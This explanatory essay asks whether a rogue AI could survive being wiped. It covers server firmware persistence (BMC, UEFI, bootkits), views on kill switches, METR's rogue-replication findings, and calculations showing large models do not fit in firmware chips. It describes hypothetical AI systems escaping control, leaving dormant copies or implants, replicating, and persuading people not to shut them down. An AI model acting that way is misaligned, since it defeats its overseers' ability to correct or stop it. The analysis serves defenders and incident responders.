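# What firmware-level malware persistence teaches about removing a rogue AI

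## Firmware, persistence and the parts of a running AI

Firmware is the code on a device's own chips that starts or runs the hardware beneath the operating system. It stays there when the device loses power, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Almost every electronic device has firmware. Most malware is stored in files on a disk, so an organisation that finds it can remove it by erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system. A small number of malicious programs have got into firmware instead, and those come back after the reinstall. Security engineers call this ability to outlast restarts, reinstallation and attempts at removal "persistence".

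The same worry arises about a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Suppose those people stop it and wipe every server it ran on. Whether any of it could remain depends on where a computer keeps code that a wipe does not reach, and on what an AI system needs to run.

### From standby power to a running operating system

A server that is plugged in but switched off is still partly on. It enters standby mode as soon as it gets mains power, as Oracle's *Attaching Administration (SP) Cables* explains for one of its servers, and shutting it down only returns it to standby. In that mode, the main processors are off but a separate "service processor" runs, according to Oracle's *Power On the Host Using the On/Standby Button*.

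Such a processor is usually called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets operators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as working separately from the operating system and from the server's other firmware. A BMC also starts up from its own chips. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XR11 server, which itemizes the machine's memory chips, lists one flash chip with the BMC's boot loader and a larger one with its main firmware. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, and both chips are separate from the disk that holds the operating system.

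When an operator turns on an Intel server, the management engine starts before the main processor. The engine is a small, separate processor in the chipset with its own firmware. AMD's processors have a counterpart. *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security Technical White Paper* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) describes Intel's engine as a 32-bit processor based on the old 486 design, with its own memory. Its first instructions are part of the silicon, and nobody can patch them. They load the next stage from flash and check Intel's signature on it. The engine then patches the controller that manages the machine's power, and the main processor comes out of reset only after that. Most Intel platforms, including servers, have the engine, but servers do not support the remote-management feature that companies use on office PCs.

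The SPI flash, a small memory chip on the motherboard, holds both the management engine's firmware and UEFI, which runs next. UEFI is the successor to the BIOS and the standard firmware that starts most modern PCs and servers. Intel's *SPI0 for Flash*, part of a chipset datasheet, describes separate regions on the chip for UEFI, the management engine and the built-in network port, with rules about which component may read or write each. Dell's server also keeps UEFI and the management engine's firmware on one chip.

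Now the main processor starts work. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides what follows into six phases. In the first four, UEFI initialises the basic hardware, sets up its security checks, brings up storage, graphics and networking, and chooses a partition to boot from. All the code up to this point can come from chips. In the fifth phase, the machine runs a boot loader from the EFI system partition, a small area of the disk for boot loaders. In the sixth, the loader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some firmware stays in main memory and keeps running alongside the operating system.

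Cards and drives add their own code. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft of NIST's guidance on protecting firmware, notes that a network card or graphics processor can carry both firmware for its own microcontroller and an "expansion ROM" that the main processor loads and runs during start-up. Disk drives and some fans also have microcontrollers with firmware, and a drive's firmware is separate from the files stored on it. Regenscheid puts the number of microcontrollers with programmable firmware in a system at tens or even hundreds.

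A server built for AI has more firmware than most servers. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* covers the BMC, the UEFI firmware, the accelerators (graphics processors that do the heavy arithmetic of running a model), the switches that connect them, the network cards, several makes of drive and each of the six power supplies. Updating the main tray one component at a time takes about 85 minutes, and the accelerator tray takes another 12.

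Malware can enter this path at the disk end. A bootkit is malware that runs during start-up, before the operating system and its defences load. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes bootkits that alter a disk's boot sectors or, on UEFI machines, files in the EFI system partition.

The main defence against them is Secure Boot, which lets start-up code run only if it carries a trusted, unrevoked signature. A software maker signs its boot loader with a private key, and the computer keeps an allowed list of certificates that can verify such signatures, along with fingerprints (hashes) of individual files that it also accepts. A separate list covers revoked certificates and files. Before running boot code, the firmware checks the revoked list and blocks the code if it finds a match. Otherwise, it checks the allowed list and runs the code only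 if it finds a match there, so it refuses unknown code as well as code known to be bad. Changing either list requires a signature from another key that the machine already trusts. The firmware checks code up to and including the boot loader, which is then responsible for checking the kernel. NSA points out that a machine set to start quickly may skip checks on components that it uses often or that have not changed.

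UEFI does the checking but cannot verify itself, so a root of trust beneath it must do so. This is the component whose correctness every later security check assumes. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, an article by an engineer at the chipmaker Infineon, describes how a dedicated piece of hardware can fill this role on servers by verifying the first firmware's signature at power-on. Intel's Boot Guard does a similar job where the computer's manufacturer has switched it on. Roots of trust can have updatable firmware too, and NVIDIA's list for the DGX H100 includes one such root of trust for the BMC and another for UEFI.

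### What outlasts a restart, a reinstall, a new disk and a power cut

Volatile memory loses its contents when the power is cut, while non-volatile memory, or storage, keeps them. A server's main memory is volatile, and rebooting is enough to clear it. Disks and flash chips are storage.

In practice, volatile and non-volatile memory are not quite so easy to separate. One of the storage controllers that Dell offers for the XR11 has a volatile cache but copies the contents to flash if the power fails, so that data on its way to the disks is not lost. The server also takes optional memory modules that fit in the ordinary memory slots and can keep their data without power. The BMC's working memory is volatile, but standby power preserves its contents until someone disconnects the server from the mains.

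"Turning it off and on again" can mean several things. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* gives three ways to make new firmware take effect on one of its AI servers, depending on the component. The operator resets the BMC to load its new firmware, and power-cycles the system for UEFI and the accelerator tray. For the root-of-trust parts and certain logic chips, the operator must cut the current to all the power supplies, by unplugging them or through an external power unit, and then restore it. Power-cycling the system alone restarts the operating system but leaves parts of the machine running throughout.

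Dell's entries and Regenscheid's map of devices together give roughly this picture. "Power cut" means removing the mains supply altogether, and "new disk" means replacing only the drive.

| Where the code or data sits | Restart of the server | Reinstalled operating system | New disk | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| BMC's working memory | Can remain | Can remain | Can remain | Lost |
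| Boot partition on the disk | Remains | Depends on the installer | Gone | Remains |
| Drive firmware | Remains | Remains | Gone with the old drive | Remains |
| UEFI and management engine, in SPI flash | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| BMC firmware, in its own flash | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Firmware of network cards and accelerators | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

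Reinstalling the operating system removes a bootkit if it erases the whole disk, but may not if it reuses the existing boot partition. MITRE warns that full clean-up is difficult unless the organisation suspects a bootkit. Replacing the disk removes anything that was stored only there.

The bottom three rows follow from a design choice that is useful to nearly everyone. Regenscheid observes that an owner can replace the operating system and its loader completely without changing the hardware and firmware beneath them. This lets people install Linux on a machine that came with Windows, but it also means that a reinstall doesn't remove malware in the SPI flash. A more thorough wipe couldn't simply include that chip, because Dell gives users no way to clear it and says the server does not function if its contents are corrupted or removed. Someone who distrusts the firmware has to overwrite it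 with a good copy rather than erase it.

### What a running AI agent needs

A rogue AI would have several parts, and some could be on a machine without the others. A model cannot run without its weights, the numbers learned in training. When the model is idle, the weights are files in storage, which are very big for a large model. To run the model, inference software loads the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators and does the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The accelerators need enough combined memory to hold the weights, or at least to work through them at a tolerable speed. That memory is volatile, so cutting the power stops the model at once but leaves the files in storage.

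So far, the model can only answer text sent to it. "A raw model is not an agent," writes Osmani, a software engineer, in the essay *Agent Harness Engineering*. To act, the model needs a surrounding program, which developers call the harness. The harness keeps track of the task, passes the model's requests to tools such as a file system or a browser, returns the results to the model and enforces limits. Because the harness is separate software, a developer can use it with a different model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company took the harness it had adapted for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

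An agent that acts on other computers also needs a network connection and credentials (the passwords and keys that make those computers accept its commands).

These parts can be in different places. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the company's hosted service for agents, in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's code executes, and the credentials stay outside the sandbox. A log called the session records every model call, tool use and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run. Wiping the machine where such an agent had been executing commands would remove the sandbox but might leave the weights, the harness and the log intact.

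The parts also differ in how hard they are to replace. Anyone can download good inference software, and harnesses are ordinary programs. Accelerators are expensive, but people rent them by the hour. The weights of a company's unreleased model are much harder to replace, because if every copy is gone, nobody can recreate the model without repeating the training. If a model's weights are public, copies exist all over the world, and cleaning up one company's servers would not remove them. The weights behind a misbehaving commercial agent may also be serving other customers without incident. In that case, the misbehaving agent differs from the others in its instructions, its tools and the record of what has happened so far.

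### Three meanings of "survival"

Separating the parts of a running AI makes it clearer that people who ask whether a rogue AI could survive a wipe may have quite different outcomes in mind.

The model itself survives a removal attempt if its weights still exist somewhere in usable form, such as on a backup disk that nobody erased or a machine that the defenders do not know about. It does not have to be running to survive, but it needs inference software, accelerators and something to start it before it can act again.

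Another possibility is that a means of restoring the model survives. This could be a program, far smaller than the model, that outlasts the wipe and starts or fetches a copy kept elsewhere. Conventional malware offers a loose precedent. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) lists two pieces of UEFI malware, LoJax and one made by the company Hacking Team, whose firmware code served to keep separate remote-access software on the target. But a surviving program can't restore the model if the defenders have found and deleted every copy of the weights.

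The last possibility is that only the AI's access survives. The AI may have collected passwords, created accounts, or left an implant, which is malicious code placed in a device to keep access to it. None of these contains any part of the model, but a different copy of the AI might use them, as might a human intruder who came across them. Such access can still be serious. For example, an official quoted by NSA calls a BMC's firmware "highly privileged", and an attacker can use it to control a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools. In the stage that incident responders call eradication, they remove every foothold an intruder has, and some of these footholds may not be on the wiped machines. A stolen key to a cloud account, for instance, keeps working after the server that leaked it has been scrapped, until somebody revokes the key.

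## Three answers to whether a rogue AI could survive removal

Public debate about stopping a rogue AI has mostly been about switching it off. Firmware-security researchers have long worked on how to trust a machine again after an intruder has controlled it. People who study AI replication worry more about machines that nobody has thought to check. Each group has its own answer to whether a rogue AI could survive removal, and each answer is stronger than its critics tend to admit.

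### Cutting the power where the model runs

The most reassuring answer is that somebody can always turn the AI off. President Trump gave a version of it in September 2026 when he said that we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

The engineering case against a rogue AI surviving removal is that a large model is hard to hide. The accelerators it needs sit in racks, use a lot of electricity, give off heat and are billed to someone. Its weights run to hundreds of gigabytes, so a copy needs similar equipment wherever it goes. On this view, anything an AI might leave in a firmware chip would be ordinary malware rather than the AI itself, and security teams already deal with malware.

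In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article from that same month, Hall put the question to Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND. Vermeer starts from the point that an AI depends on the physical world, so a company that controls the servers running a model may need only to cut their power or network connection. At a local level, he said, a cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial": "You literally unplug a cable." He also pointed to existing cryptographic and cybersecurity tools that could isolate a system if defenders know where it is running. He thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

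If the company cuts only the network, the model may keep running, but it can't reach anything outside, and investigators can still examine the memory that a power cut would erase.

Vermeer, who gave the best-known recent statement of the first answer, does not extend his confidence to the whole world. He told Hall that doing any of this globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents for such a case in a RAND paper, but these are far more speculative than disconnecting a cable.

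Researchers who are much more alarmed about AI agree that data centres are easier to control than consumer computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools that governments would need to halt AI development. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. They gave data centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, their top grade for technical readiness, meaning that there are no technological hurdles. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers got the bottom grade, for tools that lack even a working prototype. These grades strengthen the case for an off switch if dangerous models need data centres, but weaken it if such models can run on a gaming PC.

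Some of the other people Hall interviewed dislike the whole idea of a kill switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, called it "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", but suggested a version that might work, in which each data-centre chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks of a kill switch as a collection of measures that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and expects them to fail at any company that has not decided in advance how to respond. Their doubts are mostly about organisations, and neither man disputes that cutting a server's power stops it computing.

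### Trusting the machine afterwards

Firmware-security researchers start from the point where the server has been shut down and the incident seems to be over. They ask how someone who wants to use the machine again could know that it is clean.

The difficulty comes from the order in which code starts. A security program that looks for malware starts after the firmware and the operating system and relies partly on them for information about the machine, so malware in those layers can give it false information. *On the effectiveness of virtualization-based security* (2014) makes a similar point about malware in the kernel, which may have arrived before anybody applied the security measure and could then influence the measure's behaviour or disable it.

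Malware in firmware can also survive a reinstall. *Hiding in the Firmware?* (2015), a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's computer science department, calls malicious disk-drive firmware a "ghastly" threat because the drive's controller can put malware back onto a freshly installed system. *New UEFI Rootkit*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, relays a report by the security company Kaspersky on UEFI malware that survived both a reinstall and a drive replacement. The chip holding this code is soldered to the motherboard, so the code is hard to inspect. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC on a server can give an attacker a lasting foothold that is difficult or even impossible to detect.

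One common suggestion is a physical switch that somebody must flip before firmware can change. *Hiding in the Firmware?* calls this reasonable but much harder than it seems, especially for the machines that interest nation-state attackers most. A switch is easy enough to put on a desktop or laptop, but a data centre has thousands of servers, and their operators update firmware remotely to avoid visiting each one.

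Software running on a suspect machine therefore can't be the only check on whether the machine is clean. This doesn't mean that a compromised machine is lost for good, but evidence that it is clean has to come from something the attacker could not have altered. *On the effectiveness of virtualization-based security* describes one candidate, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that comes with software nobody can modify and that can record everything the computer loads. It can also start a fresh measurement on a computer that is already running, and give a small checking module sole control of the machine, so that any malware already present does not run during the check. But this still requires trusting the module, and an attacker may be able to exploit a subtle bug in it.

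These authors all have human attackers in mind, such as spies and criminals, so applying their argument to an AI is an inference. It is safe to infer that an implant written by an AI would be as hard to rule out as one from an intelligence agency, because the argument depends on which code runs first and not on who wrote it. The inference is weaker when it comes to what the implant could accomplish. A spy's implant can be useful by itself because the spy is somewhere else and can use it to get back in. If an AI has lost every copy of its weights, no AI is left to use that access.

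A few writers have come close to connecting firmware-level malware persistence with the removal of a rogue AI. Schneier on Security's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025) quotes a proposal for physical fail-safes, such as electromechanical devices that disconnect network cables, in case a rogue AI defeats the software and hardware barriers around it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies the idea of persistence directly to AI. The paper divides incident response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by denying it data centres, networks, power and the other things it depends on. "Threat neutralization" then removes the AI, and has to come before anyone restores those services, because otherwise the danger returns at nearly its old size. Gruetzemacher fears that an AI working against its pursuers would prepare for this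 by leaving dormant copies to restart once containment relaxes. Replacing the computing and network infrastructure would give nearly complete confidence that the threat had gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already approaching an existential scale.

Gruetzemacher's example is the closest a named author comes to extending the firmware researchers' worry to AI, though the worry is not quite the same. In the example, dormant copies are spread over a large number of ordinary devices. They would survive because defenders had too many devices to check, even if each one was easy to wipe.

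### Spreading instead of digging in

People who study AI replication think an AI is more likely to last by copying itself to other machines than by hiding in firmware. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, maintain those resources, and evade attempts to shut them down. That definition doesn't involve firmware. An AI with a working copy on another machine doesn't need to survive a wipe of the first one.

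The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divides an AI's ability to replicate into four parts, which include obtaining the model's weights, running them on new systems, and acquiring money or computing power. An AI would need all four, so defenders could intervene at any of them. Keeping the weights from leaving the company would be enough to prevent the rest, at least for a model whose weights have not been published.

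If an AI did manage to spread copies of itself, the group would be robust for the same reason as important online services, which companies design to keep running when a machine or even a whole site fails. Defenders would have to find every copy and be able to stop it, perhaps in a country where they have no authority. Even with great resources, governments have found insurgencies and criminal hacking groups very hard to eliminate completely. An AI could be similarly hard to eliminate without superhuman abilities, though it would need to be good at avoiding detection. Valid credentials would help, because an intruder with a working password looks much like the password's owner.

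*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also gives an institutional reason. When agents from many organisations work together in an open environment, no party has the authority to convene all the others, so nobody can enforce a shutdown of all the agents. A company might believe it had decommissioned its agents while some kept running, using resources and taking actions that outsiders could still trace to the company.

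An AI that has never copied itself can still be hard to remove if people depend on it. Governments rescue large banks because too much else would fail with them. If hospitals or power companies came to rely on an AI system in the same way, switching it off would hurt innocent people, who would have good reason to object. Users who had grown attached to it might object too. A system that is technically easy to unplug might then stay on while people argued over whose interests came first. People also can't switch off an AI in time if it gains influence faster than they can react, or so quietly that nobody sees a reason to act. A capable system might also defend itself, for instance by persuading the people about to turn it off.

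Some versions of this position claim more than the evidence supports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication would lead to a kind of evolution, in which the copies best at evading detection or making money outcompete the others until people can no longer restore control. But selection can't favor some copies over others unless they differ, and exact copies don't. To change, they would have to retrain themselves or at least adapt their methods, which is harder than copying. Computer worms are also an imperfect precedent, because a worm is small enough to run almost anywhere and a large model is not. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which treats worms that people release on purpose as a separate threat, accepts that an AI acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers.

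A more careful version of the claim, that getting rid of the last copy of a rogue AI could be very difficult, withstands these objections. It can be true even if rogue copies control only a small share of the world's accelerators, do limited damage with them, and have no prospect of taking over anything.

METR's estimates of the danger have changed. In November 2025, in a report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that agents developed over the next six months were unlikely to be capable of rogue replication if progress stayed on trend. It based this partly on the model's "time horizon" of about 2 hours 42 minutes, which means the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a human expert that long. An aggressive projection put the time horizon at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought even 20 hours would not be enough, because a replicating AI would also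 have to cope with police and fraud investigators actively looking for it.

By the following spring, METR was more concerned. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is easier than rogue replication, since such agents might never leave the company's own servers. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

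The organisation most closely associated with the replication threat found that, in early 2026, a determined company could still defeat a rogue deployment. It also expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, a period that has now passed.

### Where the answers fit together, and where they part

The three answers can all be true of the same incident. Suppose an agent misbehaves on a company's own servers. An engineer cuts the power and the agent stops, as Vermeer would expect. The engineer still has no good reason to trust a scan run on one of those servers after it restarts, which is the firmware researchers' point. And if the agent had already started a copy on rented hardware elsewhere, that copy is still running.

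*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for an off switch to be enough. People must identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity must be confined to components they can reach, and interrupting it must not create an even greater hazard. A hidden implant or a spare copy would violate the second condition, and dependence on the AI would violate the third. According to the paper, all three can still hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures for intervening.

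The disagreement is about how much work remains once the power is off, and the answer depends on seven questions. The first is how large a dangerous model has to be. If every model capable of serious trouble is far too large for the chips on a motherboard, firmware cannot hold the AI itself, and the case for a simple off switch is much stronger. Smaller dangerous models would weaken that case, because they would have more places to hide and could run on less conspicuous hardware.

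Even if the model is too big to fit in firmware, a small implant there might restore it from a copy kept elsewhere. The risk from firmware therefore depends heavily on whether such a copy exists.

It also matters who controls the power switch. The company that owns the servers can easily unplug Vermeer's cable, but a government would find it harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its deployer's control. The company, meanwhile, may not want to act. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned" with using a kill switch, since shutting a system down costs them money and may help their competitors.

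Whether a rogue AI could survive removal also depends on its skill. METR found that agents in early 2026 were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary than at engineering work that is easy to check. Hiding in firmware and keeping scattered copies running both require the skills they were bad at. One of the best arguments that an off switch would work is that the AI will probably bungle its escape, and that argument no longer holds if the gap closes.

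Better detection would help most with a machine that is switched off and under suspicion. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) presents a way to verify that a device has returned to a malware-free state, without secret keys or special hardware. A prototype on ordinary ARM hardware almost never missed malware consisting of a single instruction. If defenders could do the same for every chip in an AI server, they would have much less reason to distrust a machine after an incident. The prototype is far from that because it covers only one kind of hardware, and the method would not find a copy of the AI on a machine that nobody was checking.

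An owner who can't verify a machine can replace it, but this only helps if the replacement deserves more trust than the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an extreme case, a data centre that rival states would all have to trust. Any company in the chip supply chain might have introduced a weakness, and it is unclear what would convince every state that none had. A company that has lost confidence in a few racks can accept a lower standard, but it still needs some reason to think that the AI could not have reached the new servers or the firmware images loaded onto them.

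Finally, Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has escaped human control but has not yet set up redundant infrastructure, so it still depends on computers that defenders can identify. Unplugging those computers then might be enough to stop it. How long this period lasts depends on how quickly the AI can copy itself and how quickly people notice, agree that the problem is real, and find someone with the authority to act.

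## Whether a large model fits in firmware

How much room a model needs is the easiest part of the problem to check, because it takes only a multiplication and a few datasheets. Engineers call each number in a model's weights a parameter, and the space that the weights take up depends on how many parameters there are and how many bits store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

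Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because anyone can download and inspect its files. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release on 29 October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The model's trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, 1,000 GB at 8 bits, and 500 GB at 4 bits.

Storing each weight with fewer bits ("quantization") makes a model smaller but changes its behaviour a little. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own hardware, lists ten versions. The version labelled 4-bit is 605 GB rather than 500, or about 4.8 bits per parameter, because such formats keep some weights at higher precision. The smallest version, labelled 1-bit, averages nearly 1.9 bits per parameter and is 233 GB. Unsloth also measured how often each version's first choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the uncompressed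 model's. The 4-bit version matched 97.8% of the time and the smallest 90.6%. A different choice isn't necessarily worse, but an agent writes thousands of tokens during a task, so a model that departs from the original at about one token in eleven has many chances to go wrong.

Even if someone managed to store every weight in a single bit, Large 4 would take up 125 GB. Getting below that would require removing parameters, which would produce a different, smaller model.

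Large 4 is probably not unusually big. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their sizes, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated them by asking each model obscure factual questions, since a model needs parameters to store facts. Several are plausibly larger than the largest open model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimates have an error of about a factor of three in either direction.

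### What the chips hold

Makers of flash chips usually quote capacity in megabits, each an eighth of a megabyte. *W25Q256JV* (2018), a datasheet from the chipmaker Winbond, describes a 256-megabit SPI flash chip, which holds 32 MB. Some current servers have twice that. Supermicro's *System Specifications* for a server board with an Intel Xeon 6 processor lists 64 MB for the UEFI firmware. The management engine's firmware shares that chip, so it has less than 64 MB.

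The *BMC Firmware Function Specification* for one server board lists 32 MB of flash and 512 MB of working memory for the BMC. Many server makers build their BMCs around ASPEED chips. One of these, the AST2600, supports up to 2 GB of memory, according to *Aspeed AST2600 EVB*, the notes for a test board, but makers don't necessarily install that much. Supermicro lists "4G DDR4" for the BMCs on its recent boards, which use this chip. This presumably means 4 gigabits, or 512 MB, since the chip can't handle 4 gigabytes. The newer AST2700 supports up to 8 GB, according to the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, an unofficial tutorial for programmers.

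The right-hand column below shows how many parameters would fit at 4 bits each if the chip had nothing else on it.

| Place | Capacity | Parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| SPI flash, 256-megabit chip | 32 MB | 64 million |
| SPI flash, recent Xeon 6 board | 64 MB | 128 million |
| BMC flash, one server board | 32 MB | 64 million |
| BMC memory, same board (volatile) | 512 MB | 1 billion |
| BMC memory, AST2600 maximum (volatile) | 2 GB | 4 billion |
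| BMC memory, AST2700 maximum (volatile) | 8 GB | 16 billion |
| *For comparison: Mistral Large 4* | *500 GB* | *1 trillion* |

The top row shows how large the gap is. A 32 MB chip holds 256 million bits, enough for 64 million parameters at 4 bits each. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 124 million parameters. It could write a plausible paragraph but soon became incoherent. The 64 MB chip could barely hold this model, and only in place of the firmware, so the server would no longer boot.

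Dividing Large 4 among several chips doesn't help either. At 4 bits it would fill more than 15,000 chips of 32 MB each, far more than the tens or hundreds of microcontrollers in Regenscheid's estimate. Unsloth's 4-bit file is too large even for the Supermicro board's main memory, which has a maximum of 512 GB.

According to the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, both ASPEED BMC chips also support eMMC, the flash storage found in phones and cheap tablets, which typically holds gigabytes. That is still much too small for Large 4 but large enough for some models, so an owner who wants to wipe the server thoroughly should also wipe any eMMC attached to the BMC.

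Drive makers rarely publish the size of their controllers' firmware. This uncertainty matters less because replacing a drive also removes its firmware.

### How quickly a small processor could run the weights

Suppose that the weights did fit. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight that takes part in the calculation. The speed of the memory therefore sets a ceiling:

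tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters it uses for a token are its active parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) lists 49 billion of them, while Unsloth counts 52 billion by including the layers that convert text into numbers and back. At 4 bits per parameter, the processor must read 24.5 GB for each token, using the 49 billion figure.

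ASPEED's *Server Management* lists the AST2700 with four Cortex-A35 cores, which are small and low-power, and DDR5-3200 memory, which makes 3.2 billion transfers per second. If each transfer carries 8 bytes, as the connection width given in the unofficial guide implies, the bandwidth is 25.6 GB per second. Large 4 could then generate at most about one token per second. A narrower connection would lower that limit.

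One token per second is slow but not useless. However, this figure assumes the whole model is in the BMC's memory, which is limited to 8 GB. The processor would have to keep fetching weights from slower storage. Winbond's flash chip delivers at most 66 MB per second, so reading the 24.5 GB needed for each token would take more than six minutes. A thousand-token answer would take over four days.

NVIDIA's B300, a current accelerator, has about 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of roughly 8,000 GB per second. Two of them can hold Large 4 at 4 bits. The bandwidth of one alone would allow at most about 330 tokens per second, some 300 times the BMC's limit.

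These ceilings apply to a model writing a single text, one token per pass through the weights. An operator serving many users can get more tokens per second in total, because one reading of the weights can serve several requests. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports up to 21,000 tokens per second on one B300 from a model with 2 billion active parameters, whose single-text ceiling at 4 bits would be about 8,000. Software can also guess several tokens ahead and have the model check them together, which speeds up a single text somewhat. Neither method would make up for a BMC's shortage of memory, and both need spare computing power. Large 4 needs about 100 billion operations per token, which is a lot for four small cores that also have to manage a server.

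The model also needs working memory for its context, the text it is processing. Most language models store two sets of numbers for each token in each layer, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole context for each new token. The smallest GPT-2, released in 2019, has 12 layers, and each set has 768 numbers, so it stores 18,432 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, its full context of 1,024 tokens, or two or three pages of text, takes up about 38 MB, which is more than the 32 MB flash chip can hold.

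Newer designs need less memory for a given length of text, but people also use them with much longer texts. Mistral Large 4 has a context of a million tokens, and Unsloth recommends 630 GB of memory for the 605 GB version, and more for long contexts. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a small model in which only 6 of the 24 layers attend to the entire context. Another 5 attend to the last 256 tokens, and the remaining 13 use a less demanding operation. Designs like this help a phone run a long conversation and would help any other small device too.

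### Whether small models will close the gap

This describes 2026, and small models keep improving. If a model small enough for a firmware chip could do what Large 4 does now, the arithmetic would be out of date.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) quantifies this objection. It reports that the best models' ability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months, a trend the researchers expected to continue "for a considerable period". Shrinking a model from a trillion parameters to 64 million, a factor of about 15,600, takes just under 14 halvings. At that rate, the abilities of Large 4 would fit into 32 MB around the end of 2030.

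That date is probably much too early. Li's example of the law is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. But a tenfold reduction in three years means that the size halves about every eleven months, not every three and a half. At that rate, the 14 halvings would take more than twelve years. The law also depends on benchmarks, and the researchers who proposed it acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability accurately. A small model may match a large one on a benchmark of short questions but fall far behind on a task that takes all day.

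Li also found that small models have not improved at storing arbitrary facts. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning and using tools, and those that handle language. Better training can pack procedures and language into fewer parameters, but it can't do this for an arbitrary fact, such as the year somebody founded a particular club, because the model can't work it out and has to store it. Earlier experiments found that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter.

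To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and compared 100 open models with known release dates. If facts compressed at the rate of the densing law, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by about 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas larger models did score higher. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, would take around a trillion parameters.

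This is good evidence that a tiny model can't know as much as a large one, but it doesn't rule out a rogue AI small enough to fit in firmware. An agent with an internet connection can look up the year a club was founded. A rogue AI would most need to be able to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, and Li puts those among the abilities that do compress. So the better test is how well the smallest models of 2026 work as agents.

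Small models work better than one might expect. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, released in October 2026, takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits and outperforms the company's earlier 2.6-billion-parameter model. The company recommends it as a starting point for training on one specialised task. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a more ambitious 3-billion-parameter model for general agent work and reports a broad range of abilities for its size. It also says that most earlier small agents had learned one kind of task, and that combining their skills in a single small model "remains challenging".

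The Nanbeige model gets some of its ability from a looped design, which runs the text through the same layers more than once. Reusing layers keeps the weights small, but the processor has to read them again on each loop unless they fit in fast on-chip memory. A looped model therefore needs less storage for a given level of ability but more memory bandwidth, and a BMC is short of both.

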